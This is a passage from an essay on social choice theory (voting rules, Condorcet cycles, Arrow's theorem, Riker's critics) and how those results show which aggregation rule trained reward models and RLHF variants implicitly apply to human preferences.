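E is eliminated first, and four of its supporters move to B and two to C. D is eliminated next, and its nine supporters move to C. B is then eliminated, and its 16 supporters also move to C, so C wins.

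The other two rules use every head-to-head contest. Each cell below gives the number of people who prefer the policy on the left to the one at the top.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 |
| B | 37 | – | 16 | 26 | 22 | 101 |
| C | 37 | 39 | – | 12 | 19 | 107 |
| D | 37 | 29 | 43 | – | 27 | **136** |
| E | **37** | **33** | **36** | **28** | – | 134 |

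The totals are the Borda scores, so D wins the Borda count. E is the head-to-head winner.

The American Mathematical Society runs the same five rules on a 55-voter election and points out that each has an appealing explanation. Malkevitch (1999), in *Who Should Win This Election*, gave students 55 ballots on five choices and asked what it would mean for democracies if different reasonable methods chose different winners. The table shows that some of these winners have more support than others. A loses every contest by 37 to 18, B loses to C, D and E, and 43 of the 55 voters prefer D to C. Real elections can also produce a winner whom most voters oppose. Mackie, in *Democracy Defended*, gives the example of Margaret Thatcher, who won under plurality rule although most voters were against her.

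The choice between D and E is much harder. E gets one more vote than D in a direct comparison, but D gets three more than E in total when each is compared with the other policies. Someone who cares about direct comparisons will choose E, while someone who cares about how a policy does against all the others will choose D. Another advantage of E is that all 55 people put it in their top three, while only 45 put D there. More information about these people's rankings wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides already have all of them.

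### Majorities that contradict one another

The head-to-head results rank the five policies consistently as E D C B A. Majorities don't always do this. Ingham (2013), in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*, gives the example of a country that could escalate a war, end it, or continue as before. Suppose that three people decide:

- Ana's order is escalate, end, continue.
- Ben's order is end, continue, escalate.
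- Carla's order is continue, escalate, end.

Ana and Carla prefer escalating to ending the war. Ana and Ben prefer ending it to continuing. Ben and Carla prefer continuing to escalating. Whatever the three of them do, a majority would rather do something else. This is a majority cycle, also known as Condorcet's paradox.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If Carla arranges a first vote between escalating and ending the war, escalating wins, then loses to continuing, her favourite. Ana can prevent this by voting in the first round to end the war, even though she would rather escalate. Ending the war then wins both rounds, and Ana gets her second choice instead of her third. Cycles can also involve much larger majorities. Ingham notes that when there are at least as many options as people, every option may lose to another that all but one person prefers.

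Cycles are especially likely when options differ in several ways at once. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla divide 100 coins by majority vote, and each wants as many coins as possible.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Carla | Who prefers it to the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 33 | 33 | |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Ana and Ben |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 40 | Ana and Carla |
| 4 | 98 | 1 | 1 | Ana and Ben |

Three majority votes take the group from an almost equal division to one in which Ana gets nearly everything. Ben and Carla would then vote to return to the first proposal.

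The McKelvey–Schofield theorem generalises this to options that vary along several dimensions, such as budgets with many categories. It applies when people prefer a compromise between two options to the one they like less. With enough dimensions, there is almost never a head-to-head winner, and a chain of majority votes can lead from nearly any option to nearly any other. *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics* (Fiorina and Shepsle, 1980) quotes the observation that under majority rule "anything can happen". Even when there is a winner, an arbitrarily small change in people's preferences can remove it.

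This is because more dimensions give people more opportunities to trade. Ana can concede an issue she cares little about in return for one she cares about more, and together she and Ben can outvote whatever proposal is current.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda studied particular rules. In work published in 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow instead set out requirements that a rule ought to meet and asked which rules meet them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his requirements in their modern form.

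Let X be the set of options and Rᵢ be person i's ranking of them, possibly with ties. We write x Pᵢ y if person i strictly prefers x to y. A rule f turns everyone's rankings into a collective relation R, and x P y means that R puts x strictly above y.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile. | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every list of n rankings of X. |
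| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ) is complete and transitive. |
| Unanimity (weak Pareto) | If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y. |
| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences prevail in every profile. | There is no person k such that x Pₖ y implies x P y for all x and y in every profile. |
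| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* order x and y alike for every i, then f(R₁, …, Rₙ) and f(R₁*, …, Rₙ*) order them alike. |

Arrow's theorem is that if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions.

Head-to-head majority fails the ordering condition because it can produce cycles. The other four rules in the comparison fail independence. For example, if three of the 12 people who rank B first and E second swap them, E's Borda score rises from 134 to 137, passing D's 136, although nobody has changed how they rank D against E.

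The proof shows that any rule meeting the other four conditions has a dictator. Say that a group *controls* x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them. By unanimity, the group of everyone controls every pair. The proof shrinks this group, preserving its control over every pair, until only one person is left, who is the dictator.

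A group that can get one option ranked above another against everyone else's opposition can do the same for any pair. Suppose the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all of a group's members prefer x and everyone else prefers y. Now suppose the members rank x first, y second and a third option, z, last, while everyone else puts y first and orders x and z however they like. The collective ranking puts x above y, by assumption and independence, and y above z, by unanimity, so it must put x above z. By independence, only people's rankings of x and z can affect that result, and the outsiders could rank those two either way, so the group controls x over z. Similar steps extend its control to every other pair.

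**Control shrinks.** Take a group of two or more people that controls every pair, split it into two parts, and suppose people have these rankings:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part of the group | x | y | z |
| Second part of the group | z | x | y |
| Everyone else, if anyone | y | z | x |

The whole group prefers x to y, so the collective ranking puts x above y. If it also puts x above z, the first part has got its way against everyone else, so it controls every pair. If it doesn't, z ranks at least level with x and therefore above y. Only the second part prefers z to y, so the second part controls every pair. Either way, a smaller group has control, and repeating the argument eventually leaves one person, a dictator.

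The rankings in the last table have the same pattern as those of Ana, Ben and Carla on the war.

### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule using rankings alone can meet all five conditions on *every possible profile*, but this doesn't rule out a collective objective for the people who actually exist. For the 55 people, majorities produce a complete and consistent ranking that no member of the group imposed.

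Arrow asked for rules that could handle every profile of preferences because he imagined people choosing a rule before they knew anyone's. A perfect world model would remove that reason, because it would supply the profile before people chose a rule. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, we would expect a new collective ranking but wouldn't require it to relate to the old one in any particular way. Arrow's independence condition is a requirement of that kind, so if Little is right, it shouldn't restrict the choice of rule.

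Later theorems do apply to a single profile. They replace independence with a requirement that two pairs of options with the same pattern of preferences get the same verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why that requirement is easy to reject. Suppose Peter is very rich and Paul is very poor, and we could move some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were the rich one, since each wants more money for himself. The requirement would therefore make us approve of the transfer in both cases or neither. Anyone who thinks that poverty matters in its own right will refuse, but will then be using something other than people's rankings to construct the collective objective.

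Someone who believes in a hidden fact can therefore accept Arrow's theorem. But she presumably thinks that humanity's objective would have been different if people had wanted different things. Once she explains how it depends on what they want, she has described an aggregation rule. If the rule uses only rankings, it violates at least one of Arrow's conditions. She might say that D is better than E for this group partly because of how people rank each of them against C, so independence is false. She might also say that for some profiles there is no fact about the group's objective. Neither position is absurd, but she can't hope that these five conditions will identify the one correct rule, because they rule out every candidate.

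### Ways around the theorem

One response to Arrow's impossibility theorem is to use more information than rankings. Sen proved in 1970 that utility functions don't avoid the impossibility unless utilities can be compared between people. If everyone's utilities are measured in a common unit, adding them up satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities, but somebody must choose that unit. Harsanyi's theorem leads to the same kind of sum.

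Another method has each person grade every option with words such as "excellent" and "poor", then ranks the options by their median grades. This also meets Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, when the number of people is odd. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his framework had left out this possibility. But the method requires people to mean much the same thing by each grade. Suppose the 55 people call their first choice excellent, their second good, their third acceptable, their fourth poor and their last terrible. D and E tie for first, with a median of "acceptable". If one of the four people who rank E first, B second and D third uses "good" more generously and gives that grade to D as well, D's median rises to "good" and D wins, even though her favourite is E.

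A second response is to stop requiring an answer for every profile. If the options lie along a single line, such as possible tax rates, and people like options less the further they are from their favourite, their preferences are single-peaked, and majority preferences never cycle when the number of people is odd. But the rule's designer can't choose people's preferences. The 55 people's rankings don't fit any such line, though their majorities happen to be consistent. The designer could at least use a world model to check for cycles before anyone relied on majority rule, and would need a different rule for any case where it found one.

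We could also allow a weaker kind of collective ranking, in which x can tie with y, and y with z, even though x is strictly better than z. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that if we keep Arrow's other requirements, every remaining rule gives each member of some group a veto. The rule ranks x above y when the whole group prefers x, but never when any member prefers y. For all 55 people to have equal power, each must have a veto. Since they don't agree unanimously about any pair, all five policies tie. An incomplete ranking that includes only unanimous comparisons avoids treating disagreement as a tie, but it is no more useful here because it ranks nothing.

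Lotteries give up certainty to make the choice fairer. If we draw one person at random and adopt her ranking, nobody is a dictator in advance, and each draw produces a ranking that respects unanimity and independence. But for the 55 people, this gives A a 33% chance of coming first and E only 11%. Maximal lotteries, which no other mix of options would beat on average in head-to-head votes, do better and choose E for certain here. When majority preferences form a cycle, a lottery may well be the fairest way to decide, but it seems a strange way to find out what a group wants, because two draws can give different answers when nobody's preferences have changed.

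The remaining option is to give up independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the Borda count does. For a collective objective, this probably sacrifices the least. Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, argues that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the 2000 US presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to the choice between George W. Bush and Al Gore. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, and Arrow's condition excludes opinions about him too.

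Independence can also exclude information about fairness. The economist Marc Fleurbaey gives the example of Ann, who has ten apples and two oranges, and Bob, who has three apples and eleven oranges. To find out whether either envies the other, we have to ask whether each would like to swap baskets. A rule that satisfies independence can't use their answers when it compares the present division with a division other than the swapped one.

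The usual argument for independence is that rules without it give people a reason to lie. In the Borda count, the two people in the bottom row of the original table could pretend to rank D last. D's score would fall from 136 to 132, and E would win. Borda reportedly answered that he had designed his method for honest people. A model that accurately predicted people's real preferences would make lying on a ballot less useful, but people who knew how it worked might change their behavior to influence it.

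A more serious problem is that the result depends on the list of options. Suppose C turns out to be impossible and we take it off the list. E then has 98 Borda points and D has 93, so removing a policy that wasn't going to win changes the winner from D to E. Unlike an election, which has an official list of candidates, a choice among humanity's possible futures has no agreed list of options. Whoever writes the list would influence the ranking, and could do so just by splitting one outcome into several slightly different versions.

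Dropping only the remaining condition, unanimity, would allow little besides rules that ignore everyone's preferences on some questions and rules that reverse one person's ranking. But Sen's *liberal paradox* gives a separate reason to doubt unanimity. In his example, there is one copy of a scandalous novel, which could be read by a prude or by a man who enjoys shocking him. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man most wants the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

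If each man decides about his own reading, the collective ranking puts the second man reading above nobody reading, and nobody reading above the prude reading. But both men prefer the prude reading to the second man reading, so respecting their unanimous preference makes the ranking circular. The conflict comes from preferences about what someone else reads. Anyone constructing a collective objective therefore has to decide whether such preferences count, or else let them override people's control over their own lives.

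### Riker and his critics

The political scientist William Riker drew a much stronger conclusion from these results. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that what he called populism, the view that policy ought to be whatever the people as a body want, fails "not because it is morally wrong, but merely because it is empty" (quoted in Ingham). If he was right about a single country, the case for a collective objective of humanity would look hopeless.

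According to Kurrild-Klitgaard's *Empirical social choice* (2014), majority cycles and differences in results between voting methods are central to Riker's research programme. Riker also argued that people can manipulate votes, and that because we rarely know when they have done so, we can't trust any result to reflect what voters want.

The point about voting methods is true of the 55 people, but it doesn't justify the word "empty". A loses every head-to-head contest by 37 to 18, and that is a fact about the group whichever rule one prefers. Mackie adds that the Borda and head-to-head winners coincide in most practical circumstances. Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn replied to Riker in *Democracy and Social Choice* (1986) from a position closer to Rousseau's. They argued that if votes are evidence about a correct answer, a voting rule should be judged by its reliability, which Arrow's theorem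 doesn't address. Their argument is a good defence for someone who already has grounds for believing in a correct answer, but it can't supply those grounds.

Riker's critics disagree most about cycles. Mackie argues that they are rare in real politics, and that experiments have falsified the McKelvey–Schofield results because groups voting by majority rule tend to settle on an outcome. Ingham replies that this misreads the theorems, which describe people's preferences. A group can settle on an option even though a majority would prefer another. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of cycles in the real electorates they studied, but Ingham points out that those electorates were choosing between a limited number of options. The finding doesn't cover decisions with many more options, such as budgets and combinations of tax rates.

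Mackie may well be right about elections with a few candidates, where one left–right dimension often dominates. A collective objective is more like a budget, because it has to rank outcomes that differ in wealth, climate, freedom, safety and much else. Riker's argument is therefore stronger against a collective objective found by majority comparisons than against ordinary democracy. But it doesn't rule out other methods. The Kemeny rule and the Borda count still produce a ranking when majority preferences form a cycle, although somebody has to choose between the two rules.

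Manipulation is the weakest part of the argument. It is a reason to distrust election results as a record of what people want, but people who vote dishonestly still have preferences, and an observer who knew those preferences could tell which results reflected them.

Riker's conclusion is also far too broad. *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* gives the example of the minimum wage, whose apparent popularity the conclusion would call into question. With only two options, majorities can't cycle and all five rules agree, so "most people want this" is either true or false. Riker's argument holds only when there are three or more options and defensible rules disagree. In that case, "what the people want" doesn't pick out one answer until somebody specifies a rule. For the 55 people, this leaves the choice between D and E open but gives no support to A.

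In his alternative, Riker required only that voters be able to remove officials from power. Coleman and Ferejohn objected that if votes reveal nothing about what people want, voting an official out reveals nothing either. Mackie (2009), in *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, similarly argues that Riker's proposal amounts to removing officials at random, and that its justification relies on the popular will Riker had rejected. Ingham imagines a system in which an incumbent loses only if a majority votes for a challenger and a hundred dice all land on six. Voters could remove officials under this system, as Riker required, but officials would have no reason to care what voters wanted.

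Ingham thinks that anyone who gives up on a popular will should prefer direct democracy. He finds an early version of this view in Hobbes, who held that the will of the people in a democracy is whatever a majority of their assembly enacts. Outside the assembly, Hobbes thought, the people are only a crowd with no will of their own. His definition makes the will of the people easy to identify, but only where there is an assembly. Humanity doesn't have one, so by his definition it has no will for a world model to find.

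## Finding the rule hidden in a trained reward model

When an AI company trains a reward model, it combines many people's judgments into one scoring of outputs, and someone may then say that the system has learned human preferences. Combining judgments requires an aggregation rule, so the model applies one even if nobody chose it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, suggest using the requirements of social choice theory as an "audit vocabulary" for trained systems. An auditor who knows how developers prepared the data and fitted the model can often work out which rule the model applies.

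### Fitting the scores

Suppose the responses that people compare are the five policies A to E, and call their scores r. With the Bradley–Terry formula written as σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), the model predicts that a person chooses y over z with probability σ(r_y − r_z). For each comparison, developers compute a penalty called the loss:

ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ),

where g is the preferred response's score minus the other's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Training looks for the scores with the smallest total loss. The total can't reach zero for the 55 people, because any gap between D and E that reduces the loss on one side's answers increases it on the other's.

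### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Halpern and colleagues prove what the scores amount to in an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each response that can take any value. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had earlier stated the result for language models, and the key equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments. If every pair comes up equally often, the proof runs:

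1. Let P(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z. The average loss on this pair is P(y, z) times the loss when y wins, plus P(z, y) times the loss when z wins.
2. A small increase in r_y changes that average at the rate σ(r_y − r_z) − P(y, z), which is the share the model predicts for y minus the true share.
3. At the minimum, no small change in r_y can reduce the total loss, so these rates add up to zero over all the other responses. The predicted shares for y therefore have the same sum as the true shares.
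4. The sum of the true shares is y's Borda score divided by the number of people. For D it is 136/55, or 2.47.
5. Now add ½ to both sums, as if y had tied with itself. The predicted side becomes f(r_y), where f(t) = σ(t − r_A) + σ(t − r_B) + … + σ(t − r_E). This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with t.
6. So one response has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

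For the 55 people, the fit gives these scores. Only the gaps between them matter, so A's is set to zero.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 72 | 101 | 107 | **136** | 134 |
| Fitted score | 0 | 0.45 | 0.54 | **0.98** | 0.95 |

The model ranks D first. It correctly predicts every policy's average share, but not the results of individual contests. It predicts that 50.8% of people choose D over E, when 49.1% do, and that 39% choose C over D, when 22% do.

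An auditor can use these mismatches as a first test. If everyone's choices came from one hidden set of scores with Bradley–Terry noise, then with enough data the predictions would be right for every pair. Large errors that persist mean that people want different things or that their mistakes follow some other pattern, so the scores are not the hidden quantity the model assumes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer another test, which fits a range of possible scores to each response instead of a single number. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot used mostly by people from high-income families who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students. Training on a single score would make the chatbot mention the grants less, while a wide range would show that users are divided by something the model has no data on, such as income. In an experiment on data that mixed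 ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, the method detected the conflict without being given any information about it. It can't show whether a wide range comes from conflicting values or careless answers, because single anonymous answers don't contain that information.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda winner is not the majority's favourite. Three of five people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue, but red wins with 7 points to blue's 6. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda winners as compromises that no group strongly objects to, and mention the criticism that this favours bland responses. Their description fits red but not D, because ten of the 55 people put D fourth, while nobody puts E below third.

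The ranking also depends on how often the developers include each response in comparisons. In the general version of the theorem, a response's Borda score is its chance of beating a response drawn from the developers' sampling distribution. D leads because it beats C by a wide margin. If C were drawn less than about 71% as often as each of the other policies, E would overtake D.

Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to eᵝʳ, where r is the response's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. D leads E by 0.03 points. A chatbot that originally gave the two equally often would give D 3% more often than E if β were 1, and about 22 times as often if β were 100. A chatbot that originally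 gave E far more often might still do so after training. An auditor who wants to recover the ranking should therefore look at how much training changed each response's probability, not at which response is now most common.

### When developers take the majority first

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting the model, and discard the size of the majority as noise. The 28 to 27 vote for E over D then counts the same as a unanimous one. Each P(y, z) becomes 1 or 0, so by the same proof the model ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. E wins four contests, D three, C two, B one and A none, so E comes first.

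(The proof needs a small change here. Because these labels never contradict one another, the model could keep reducing its loss by stretching the gaps between scores forever. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a solution and preserves the result.)

This helps explain why papers seem to disagree about which rule reward models apply. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens reward models to Copeland's rule instead of Borda's. But in its example every pair is either unanimous or evenly split, and the two rules agree in such cases.

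Developers may also collect only one person's answer for each pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that reward models then respect pairwise majorities. But the majority for each pair is then just the one label collected, which may differ from what most people prefer. If one of the 55 people were picked at random to compare E with D, the label would favour E only 51% of the time.

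So the same 55 people yield D or E depending on a step a developer might regard as cleaning the data. Someone who believes in a hidden fact could say that one of the two procedures is mistaken, but the comparisons don't show which. The result also conflicts with her own assumption that the Bradley–Terry model is true. If it were, the better of any two responses would win both the majority and the higher Borda score, and the order of the steps would make no difference.

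### Adding a near copy

Suppose a developer adds E*, a lightly reworded version of E that all 55 people rank just below the original. E gains 55 Borda points, while D gains only 27, from the people who prefer D to E. The totals are now 189 for E and 163 for D. A reward model fitted to individual comparisons therefore switches its top choice from D to E, although nobody has changed their mind about the original five policies.

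One copy matters so much because a ranking counts a trivial preference as much as a strong one. If people chose between E and its copies by tossing a coin, each copy would add 27.5 points to E and 27 to D, and E would need five copies to overtake D. A language model can easily produce that many paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of versions in a dataset often reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses.

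Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard training lacks a property they call robustness to approximate clones. A method has this property if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the scores by as little as we like. To demonstrate the problem, they had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original data scored romance highest, while the one trained after they added near copies scored art highest. They say the demonstration doesn't show how common the problem is.

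Their fix weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. In one example, three responses at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near copy of the third changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24, and the third response and its copy split the remaining 0.42. Procaccia and colleagues prove that training with these weights is robust to approximate clones.

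The proof assumes that people choose almost at random between two almost identical responses. Suppose E and E* each get half of E's old weight. If people choose between them at random, D stays ahead however many copies share that weight. But if all 55 people choose E over E*, the assumption fails and E still wins.

The repair also requires somebody to decide which responses are close. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the chosen distance measure and space of possible responses. For a collective objective, this means deciding whether futures with a $50 carbon tax and a $51 carbon tax count as the same.

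A fact about what people want shouldn't depend on how many paraphrases a dataset contains. If people's choices followed the Bradley–Terry model, fitting it to enough data would recover the same scores whichever responses were included. An auditor can test this by adding paraphrases, collecting new comparisons and fitting the model again. If the scores of the old responses change by more than sampling error and any penalty on large scores would explain, those scores are not facts about what people want.

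### Contradicting everyone

When every response has its own score, a reward model never reverses a unanimous preference, because the Borda count never does. Real reward models must also score responses that nobody has compared, so they compute each score from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. In the simplest, linear version, the score is a weighted sum of the features.

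Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that a linear model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with many similar losses, can contradict a preference that everybody shares. (Their proof contains an incorrect value, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that correcting it leaves the result intact.) The proof uses six responses. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, observe that four are enough, as in this example:

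| Answer | Detail | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 1 |
| K | 2 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 0 |
| L* | 0.99 | 0.005 |

Two-thirds of people like both features and care four times as much about a point of politeness as about a point of detail. Their order is J, K, L*, L. The other third dislike detail and don't care about politeness, so their order is L*, L, K, J. Everybody prefers L* to L, but if everybody compares every pair, the best-fitting weights are about 0.34 for detail and 0.19 for politeness, which rank L above L*.

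To rank this pair correctly, the model would have to weight politeness more than twice as heavily as detail. That would worsen its predictions for the pairs that differ a lot, which affect the total loss much more than the tiny difference between L and L* does.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible models can still have this problem, whether they compute the score with a polynomial of any fixed degree or with a neural network that has one hidden layer of any fixed width above one. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the kind of network behind current chatbots. But the examples become more contrived as the models grow. The construction for polynomials of degree 10 needs 112 carefully placed responses, so the theorem doesn't show that large reward models often make this mistake.

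Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often such reversals happen in a real dataset from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups discussing political questions. Each group of five people had ranked four statements. A linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Some of the second figure is not due to the model being linear, since the Borda count overrides some majorities anyway. Nasipuri and colleagues' method for avoiding reversals reduced the figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. All these figures measure how well the models matched the ballots used to fit them, which is an easier test than predicting new ballots.

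Ge and colleagues prove that no linear rule based only on majority labels always respects unanimity, because a label doesn't show whether the vote was 28 to 27 or 55 to 0. Their own rule also uses the unanimous preferences, and it fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most head-to-head wins.

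Better data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction of difference between responses equally and all the differences are the same size. Even then, the model's ranking can contradict majority preferences.

Hardly any preference is unanimous among eight billion people, so the failure matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A response could then be better on every principle and still get a lower score.

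Unlike the dispute between D and E, this defect is an error whether the collective objective is a fact, a convenience or a choice, because no sensible rule puts L above L*. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with only one person, whose preferences follow a linear formula exactly. If training limits the size of the weights, the model can still rank two responses in the wrong order, even though there is clearly a fact to find. The failure is therefore a reason to distrust a reward model's output, but it isn't evidence against a hidden fact.

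### Keeping the cycles

Majority preferences can run in a circle, as they did for Ana, Ben and Carla on the war. Suppose 100 people now face the same three options:

| Number of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Escalate | End | Continue |
| 35 | End | Continue | Escalate |
| 25 | Continue | Escalate | End |

Escalating beats ending the war by 65 to 35, ending it beats continuing by 75 to 25, and continuing beats escalating by 60 to 40. The Borda scores are 110 for ending the war, 105 for escalating and 85 for continuing. A reward model would put ending the war first and predict that most people prefer it to escalating, even though 65 of the 100 prefer escalating. Since the model gives each option one number, it produces a ranking from any data, so its ranking is no evidence that the group's preferences contained one.

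A **maximal lottery**, the mix of options that no other mix would beat on average, keeps the cycle. Here it escalates with probability 50%, ends the war with probability 20% and continues with probability 30%. We can check it against ending the war for certain. Half the time the lottery escalates, which beats ending the war by 30 votes. Three times in ten it continues, which loses by 50. The average margin is 0.5 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 0, a tie. The same calculation gives zero against the other two options. *A Minimaximalist Approach* explains that a solution of this kind always exists, because it is the equilibrium of a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

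Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot towards such an equilibrium. As Halpern and colleagues describe it, two versions of the chatbot answer the same prompt, and a preference model predicts which answer a randomly chosen person would prefer. The goal is the version with the highest worst-case win rate against any other version, and training approaches it by having the chatbot compete with versions of itself. For a single prompt with a limited set of responses and no penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, the result is the maximal lottery.

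If one option beats each of the others, the lottery chooses it every time. Nash learning would therefore pick blue for the five people and E for the 55, while a reward model trained on the same individual comparisons picks red and D. Exact copies of a response don't affect Nash learning, but near copies can, however close they are to the original.

In one respect this treats disagreement more honestly, since it doesn't impose a ranking where majorities conflict. But somebody has to choose it over a reward model, and its probabilities are easy to misread. Ending the war is the first choice of 35% of the people but gets a probability of 20%, which depends on the margin by which continuing beats escalating. If more people came to prefer continuing over escalating, the probability of ending the war would rise, even if nobody changed their mind about how ending it compares with either alternative.

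## Testing how far the answer depends on the rule

Arrow's theorem implies that any rule based on rankings will have problems on some profile, but not how often this happens in practice. Someone with a particular profile can test how far the answer depends on the rule by running several rules on it and noting which comparisons come out the same every time. She can treat those comparisons as findings about the people. Everything else in the ranking depends partly on her choice of rule.

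For the 55 people, Borda, Kemeny and Copeland agree on nine of the ten pairs of policies. All three put D and E above C, C above B, and B above A, which leaves only the order of D and E open. Maximin also puts D and E at the top, but it ranks the other three A, B, C, because their worst head-to-head results are 18, 16 and 12 votes. Adding maximin reduces the agreement to six pairs. Plurality ranks the policies A, B, C, D, E, the reverse of Kemeny's ranking, so adding it leaves no pair on which all five rules agree.

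There are good reasons to leave out plurality, which ignores everything below first place, but they don't come from the data. A stricter test would accept only the comparisons on which all the *people* agree. This avoids choosing between rules, but there is no pair of policies that all 55 people rank in the same order, so the test would accept no comparisons here.

### How often majorities run in a circle

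Rules are especially likely to disagree when there is a majority cycle, since every option in the cycle loses to another. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) counted how many ranked-choice elections and online polls had a head-to-head winner. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys from 59 countries and turned each person's 11-point ratings of parties or candidates into a ranking.

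| Data | Cases | No head-to-head winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 2 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
| Surveys about parliamentary elections | 212 | 0 |
| Surveys about presidential elections | 41 | 1 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 |

The one cycle in the surveys, from Peru's 2011 presidential election, disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups. Cycles among less popular options are rare too. *Estimating the Probability of a Voting Cycle* (Song, 2021) found 206 cycles among 181,579 groups of three politicians whom people rated in German surveys, or about 1 in 900. If every ranking were equally likely, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 1 time in 11.

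Barbaro and Kurella think the main reason is ideology. Voters tend to see parties as lying between left and right, and seldom put the one in the middle last. Even close results therefore rarely produce cycles. In their Dutch sample from 2017, the liberal party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the Greens by 8. If both results flipped, there would be a cycle, but the only ranking that helps to flip both is Greens, VVD, D66, which just 50 of the 938 respondents held. (A cycle would also arise if only D66's win over the Greens flipped.)

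The McKelvey–Schofield theorem allows any point in the space to be an option, but the surveys covered at most nine parties. So the theorem doesn't necessarily give us reason to expect more cycles, even though it took three dimensions to describe people's ratings in about half of these elections.

The online polls are a bigger problem for the idea of a collective objective. About 26% had no head-to-head winner, although some of these were probably ties, which are common in small groups. The polls that did have a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine options. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) similarly found a strict winner in 86% of a large and varied collection, but in only 37% of its rankings of cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some option was unbeaten but tied with another.

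There is less evidence from AI, and it is mixed. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) compared a small language model with four versions of it trained on different selections or weightings of human feedback. Three voting rules (Borda, Copeland and Kemeny) and two statistical models all ranked the five language models in the same order. When the researchers resampled the data, Kemeny produced the same full ranking 94% of the time.

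*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge. But the "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and there is little reason to expect these to agree. The researchers also checked every set of three from six such measures, so they had many chances to find a cycle in each subject.

In theory, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of options grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this for a chatbot's possible responses, assuming that people's preferences are random in a certain sense. The proof divides the responses into separate groups of three, each with some minimum chance of forming a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely and there are many voters, 30 responses give ten such groups, and the chance that at least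 one of them forms a cycle is about 60%. Real preferences are much less random than this, but humanity also has far more possible futures than a ballot has parties.

### Disagreement without a cycle

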